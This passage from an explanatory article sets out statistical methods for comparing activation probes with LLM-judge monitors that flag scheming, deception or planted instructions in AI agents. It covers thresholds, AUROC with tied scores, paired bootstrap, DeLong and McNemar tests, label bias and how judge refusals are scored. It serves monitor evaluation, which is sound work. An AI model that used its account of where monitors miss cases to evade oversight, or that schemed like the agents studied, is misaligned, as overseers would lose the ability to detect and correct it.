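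A developer can also set the threshold with a safety margin, though the monitor will then catch fewer bad cases. With a threshold certified to keep the FPR under 10%, one of Gao's activation monitors had an FPR of 6.4% and caught 77% of bad cases. Without the margin, it caught 81%, but its FPR was 11.4%, above the limit.

Fixing the review budget avoids part of the problem. Gulati and Wunder first set thresholds on training data to give the probe and judge equal precision (the share of flagged answers that were wrong). The precisions no longer matched on the test data, so Gulati and Wunder instead ranked the answers and reviewed the same number of top-ranked ones for each monitor. This keeps the workload fixed, but a new kind of harmless traffic that scores highly can still fill the review budget. Ranking also doesn't suit a monitor that has to block a reply immediately, before the rest of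 the day's traffic has arrived.

A yes/no judge's false-alarm rate can also change with the type of prompt. In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash raised far more false alarms on harmless security questions than on ordinary prompts. A developer can correct this in a probe by raising its threshold, but has to rewrite the prompt of a judge that gives only a verdict.

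## How should a fair comparison be designed and tested?

A researcher may compare a judge with a probe to learn which model holds more information about the cases, while a developer wants to know which monitor will work better in use, with its actual output and threshold. These questions can have different answers. For example, Qwen2.5's p(YES) ranked its grade-school maths answers about as well as the probe did, but in a review of 5% of the answers, its one-word verdict could have found at most about half as many errors as the probe.

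### Information held and performance as deployed

The model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain anything about a case that is missing from the text. Gao concludes that an ideal reader of the same text would do at least as well as any probe. Saying that a probe "holds more information" than a judge therefore means only that this probe extracts more from the text than this judge does.

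A comparison between a probe and an LLM judge is fair only if both have the same information at the same time. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* removed the agent's private reasoning from each transcript before the judge read it. A probe on the agent's activations could still use that reasoning, so part of its lead over such a judge would come from the missing text. Conversely, a judge that reads finished transcripts has an advantage over a probe that must score an action before the agent takes it, because the judge can also see what happened afterward.

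Researchers should use the judge's most fine-grained output available when they want to know which monitor extracts more information from the text. When they want to know which will work better in deployment, there is a good case for scoring a yes/no judge on its verdicts alone. Reviewers who see only flags can't rank them by p(YES). In the earlier example of a million transcripts, losing that ranking cut the average number of catches from 14 to 0.5. Reporting the graded result for a product that gives only verdicts would therefore overstate how many catches to expect.

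This is an argument for reporting the verdict's TPR and FPR, not its AUROC.

Even when both monitors give graded scores, the one with the higher AUROC can perform worse in use. Gao retrained a monitor that predicts whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request, concentrating on FPRs below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold meant for a 10% FPR, its TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its actual FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao had already looked at the test results, and a version aimed at a 5% FPR did worse than the original, so this doesn't show that the retraining method reliably improves monitors.

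### Three designs

| Design | Question it answers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Get a graded score from the judge and compare rankings | Which monitor orders the cases better? | The score reflects the same judgement as the verdict |
| Cut the probe's score to yes or no and compare error rates | Which monitor does better at the chosen thresholds? | The probe's threshold is sensible and doesn't come from the test data |
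| Set the probe to the judge's FPR and compare TPRs | Which monitor catches more at the judge's operating point? | A developer would accept that FPR |

A graded score is suitable for comparing how much information the monitors' judgements contain, provided the score reflects the same judgement as the yes/no verdict. The probability that the judge assigns to answering YES, p(YES), meets this condition. A numerical rating may not, because asking for a number can change the judgement.

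A graded judge also gives researchers more to tune, such as the prompt and the rating scale. They should tune the judge and the probe on the same terms, without using test results. Gulati and Wunder fixed one probe configuration in advance and used it in all six settings. In the scheming study, researchers tried 15 prompts with each of three models on synthetic transcripts, then tested the selected judges on 7,500 transcripts from other environments.

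Converting the probe's scores to yes/no verdicts puts both monitors in the same format, but the researcher's choice of threshold can then decide which one comes out ahead. In the earlier examples, the judge's strict verdict has an FPR of 1% and a balanced accuracy of 0.681. The weaker probe catches only about half as many bad cases at that FPR. Yet it has a higher balanced accuracy than the judge if the researcher sets a threshold that gives it an FPR between 4% and 60%, and a lower one outside that range.

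Choosing the threshold on the test data adds a bias. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* by treating 44,503 people from 100 studies as a whole population. They drew 1,000 simulated studies at each of several sizes and picked the cutoff with the highest Youden's J in each study. These cutoffs overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points in studies with 100 participants and 1.8 points in studies with 1,000. Fixing the cutoff in advance avoided this bias.

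Only a tenth of these people had major depression, so a study of 100 had about ten cases. Tests of monitors can have nearly as few bad cases; *AgentDecept* had 37 deceptive trajectories. A judge that gives only yes/no verdicts has no threshold to choose, so all the bias from choosing one would favour the probe.

The remedy is to set the probe's threshold on separate data, which requires a minimum number of harmless cases. If a threshold has a true FPR of α, the chance that m independent harmless cases all score at or below it is (1 − α)^m. With an FPR of 5% and 59 cases, that chance is just under 5%. So a developer who wants 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 5% needs at least 59 harmless cases, and with exactly 59 must flag only scores above the highest of them. For a 1% limit, the minimum is 299 cases. In one of Gao's tests, which had 23 independent harmless tasks, no threshold qualified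 even for a 10% limit.

Even with enough cases, a threshold can miss its target FPR. In Gao's test of agents facing planted instructions, thresholds meant to keep the FPR at or below 10% gave FPRs of 18.7% to 20.0%. The researcher is then comparing two yes/no monitors with different FPRs, and their TPRs alone can't show which is better.

Setting the probe to the judge's FPR solves that problem, at the price of some extra uncertainty that the usual significance tests leave out.

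### The paired bootstrap

Researchers normally run both monitors on the same cases, and some cases are hard for both. A paired test accounts for this, which usually gives a narrower interval for the difference between the monitors.

The most flexible method is the paired bootstrap. The researcher builds a new test set by drawing cases at random from the original, with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn case keeps both monitors' outputs. The researcher then recalculates the difference between the monitors and repeats the process, often 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences gives a 95% confidence interval. The widely used R package described in *pROC* applies this method to both AUROC and partial AUROC. By default, it draws bad and harmless cases separately, so the number of each stays fixed.

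Each bootstrap draw has to keep related cases together. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* compares models that grade eye disease. It includes a dataset with two eyes per patient, and its bootstrap draws patients rather than images. A bootstrap for agents should likewise draw whole tasks, with all their attempts, because repeated attempts at one task give less information than the same number spread across different tasks.

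The bootstrap can't produce an event that never happened in the test. If a judge raised no false alarms on 200 harmless cases, every redrawn test set will also have none, and the interval for its FPR will run from 0% to 0%, even though the true FPR could be as high as about 1.5%.

### DeLong's test when most pairs tie

DeLong's test is the standard way to compare two AUROCs from the same cases. For each monitor, it calculates the share of harmless cases that each bad case outscores, and the share of bad cases that outscore each harmless case. It then uses the variation in these shares, and their correlation between the two monitors, to estimate a standard error for the difference in AUROC. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains the method in more technical terms.

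Ties don't invalidate the test. *Optimal sampling ratios in comparative diagnostic trials* (2012) uses DeLong's statistic for ratings with few levels precisely because it gives ties half credit, whereas the paper's other statistic doesn't allow them. For a yes/no verdict on m bad cases and n harmless ones, the standard error of the AUROC is almost exactly

½ × √[TPR × (1 − TPR)/m + FPR × (1 − FPR)/n]

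which is the standard error of balanced accuracy.

DeLong's test can show that a gap in AUROC isn't due to chance, but not whether it comes from ties or from poorer judgement. For example, the judge's verdict at 1% FPR has an AUROC 0.175 below the weaker probe's. With 200 bad and 200 harmless cases, that gap would be more than six standard errors, so the p-value would be tiny. Yet the judge would still catch nearly twice as many bad cases as the probe at the same 1% FPR.

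The test also treats both monitors as fixed. According to *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, the test covers only the variation from drawing different test cases. Retraining the probe could also change the result. When Gulati and Wunder trained their probe from different random starting points, its AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.014, which matters when two monitors' AUROCs differ by 0.02.

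### McNemar's test for two verdicts

Once both monitors give yes/no verdicts, McNemar's test can compare their TPRs. Suppose a judge and a probe run at the same FPR on a test set with 200 bad cases. The judge catches 168 of them (84%) and the probe 138 (69%).

| | Probe flags | Probe doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 123 | 45 | 168 |
| Judge doesn't flag | 15 | 17 | 32 |
| Total | 138 | 62 | 200 |

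The 123 cases that both catch and the 17 that both miss don't help to separate the monitors. That leaves 60 disagreements. If the monitors were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the judge would win about 30 of them. It won 45. McNemar's statistic is

(45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 900/60 = 15

A value this large would occur by chance about once in 10,000 tests. The judge leads by 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 22.

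*Compbdt* (Roldán-Nofuentes, 2020) recommends a slightly more cautious version for test sets of 100 to 1,000 cases. It subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which gives 14.0 here. An exact calculation is safer when there are few disagreements. *TRIAGE* notes that researchers often prefer a variant called mid-p for small and moderate samples.

The table can also help decide whether to combine the monitors. Flagging a case when either one does would catch 183 of the 200, including 15 that only the probe caught, though with more false alarms.

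If the FPRs differ, the researcher should run the test separately on the harmless cases. In a single test on all cases that counted each verdict as right or wrong, the more common kind of case would dominate the result. Roldán-Nofuentes also gives a joint test of whether two monitors differ in TPR or FPR.

### The uncertainty from matching

The interval of 8 to 22 points is too narrow if the researcher matched the FPRs on the test set. Suppose the test set also has 200 harmless cases. The judge flags 32 of them, so the researcher moves the probe's threshold until the probe flags 32 as well. McNemar's test treats this threshold as fixed, but a different 200 harmless cases would have led to a different threshold.

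This matters more when the probe's ROC curve is steeper. For the bell-curve probe, each additional percentage point of FPR near this operating point raises TPR by about 1.5 points. If the two monitors' false alarms overlap about as much as their catches do, the interval for the judge's lead widens to roughly 3 to 27 points. With 2,000 harmless cases, it would be about 7 to 23 points. Adding harmless cases, which are usually easy to collect, therefore removes most of the added uncertainty.

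At an FPR of 1%, the probe's curve is about seven times as steep, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the matched FPR changes the probe's TPR by about 1 percentage point.

Dowd and colleagues warn that a simple interval for the TPR on an ROC curve treats the harmless cases as if their whole distribution were known. They instead resample both the bad and the harmless cases in each bootstrap round and recalculate the threshold. To compare a probe with a judge, a researcher would also recalculate the judge's FPR in each round and set the probe's threshold to match it.

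### A trained probe against an untrained judge

Even when both monitors give equally fine-grained outputs, a bigger difference can remain, because researchers usually train the probe on labelled cases but give the judge only a prompt.

*Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which tries to predict a language model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems, includes a useful control, a trained classifier that used nine features and no activations. This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.705, compared with 0.760 for a probe trained on activations and 0.480 for an untrained judge, which was no better than guessing. Training without activations was therefore enough to achieve about 80% of the probe's lead over the judge. The remaining gap of 0.055 may be due to chance, since the test had only 135 families of problems and the interval for a closely related probe ran from 0.65 to 0.82.

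One fair option is to train the judge too. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026), which tests monitors for agents that manage computer networks, uses a fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge in its main comparison and reports results for untrained judges separately.

A fair comparison may not require fine-tuning the judge. In the scheming study, using 2,000 labelled synthetic transcripts to pick the best of 15 prompts raised the partial AUROC of an open model, Kimi K2.6, by 0.19 over a basic prompt. Fine-tuning on the same transcripts brought no significant further gain. If a trained probe beats a judge with one untested prompt by less than 0.19, that is weak evidence that the probe is the better monitor.

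Labels can also improve on p(YES), usually by combining it with other signals, as in the fairer test that Gulati and Wunder suggested.

An untrained judge is still the right comparison for a developer who has no labels. The comparison should then include the cost of labelling as well as the cost of running each monitor.

### Labels from a similar judge

Many datasets get their labels from a language model. If the judge under test is a similar model, it may make the same mistakes as the labeller, and those mistakes would be scored as correct.

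Suppose 200 transcripts are truly bad, but the labelling model labels only 160 of them as bad and the other 40 as harmless. A judge similar to the labelling model flags 130 of the 160 and none of the 40, while a probe flags 70% of both groups. Measured against these labels, the judge's TPR is 81% and the probe's is 70%, but across all 200 bad transcripts the judge catches only 65% and the probe still catches 70%. The labels also count the 28 bad transcripts that the probe flags among the 40 as false alarms.

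This error favours the judge, while scoring its yes/no verdict by AUROC penalises it. The two effects can cancel out, so a result that looks reasonable may contain both. Correcting only the output format could then make the comparison less accurate.

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* avoided model-made labels in its test set. It gave some agents a harmful secret task and used code to check whether they had completed it. A language model did filter the synthetic transcripts, but it was given the agent's instructions, so it only had to confirm a known plan, which is much easier than discovering one.

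Their test set has a different gap because they dropped the roughly 49% of transcripts in which an agent had a secret task but failed to complete it. A deployed monitor would also encounter failed attempts.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

A probe always returns a number, but a judge sometimes refuses to answer or writes something the software can't read as a score. The researcher has to decide what to record in those cases.

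In the scheming study, missing scores were set to 5 on the scale from 1 to 10, whereas *Telling FIBS* counted a refusal as maximum suspicion. The choice hardly matters if missing scores are rare, but a judge may refuse mostly when a transcript contains something dangerous. If it refuses one in ten bad transcripts and no harmless ones, moving the default from the bottom of the scale to the top can raise the judge's AUROC by as much as 0.10.

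Giving refusals a middle score counts every refusal as a pass at a strict threshold. A comparison of monitors as deployed should treat refusals the way the deployed system will. If a refusal sends the transcript to a human reviewer, it should count as a flag in both the TPR and the FPR.

Dropping difficult cases also changes the test. Gulati and Wunder excluded answers that reached the length limit before finishing. If they had counted these as wrong, Llama's error rate on the harder maths problems would have been 55% instead of 49%.

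### What to report

A short list of details would let readers check whether output resolution has affected a comparison:

- The output format of each monitor, with the judge's exact question and the rule for refusals and unreadable answers.
- The number of distinct scores each monitor gave on the test set, and the size of the largest group of tied cases.
- The tie rule behind any AUROC, and how the software joins the points on the curve, which Muschelli asks researchers to state.
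- The TPR and FPR at each operating point, with the raw counts and the data used to set the threshold.
- A paired interval for the difference between the monitors, stating whether it allows for the matching of FPRs and the training of the probe.
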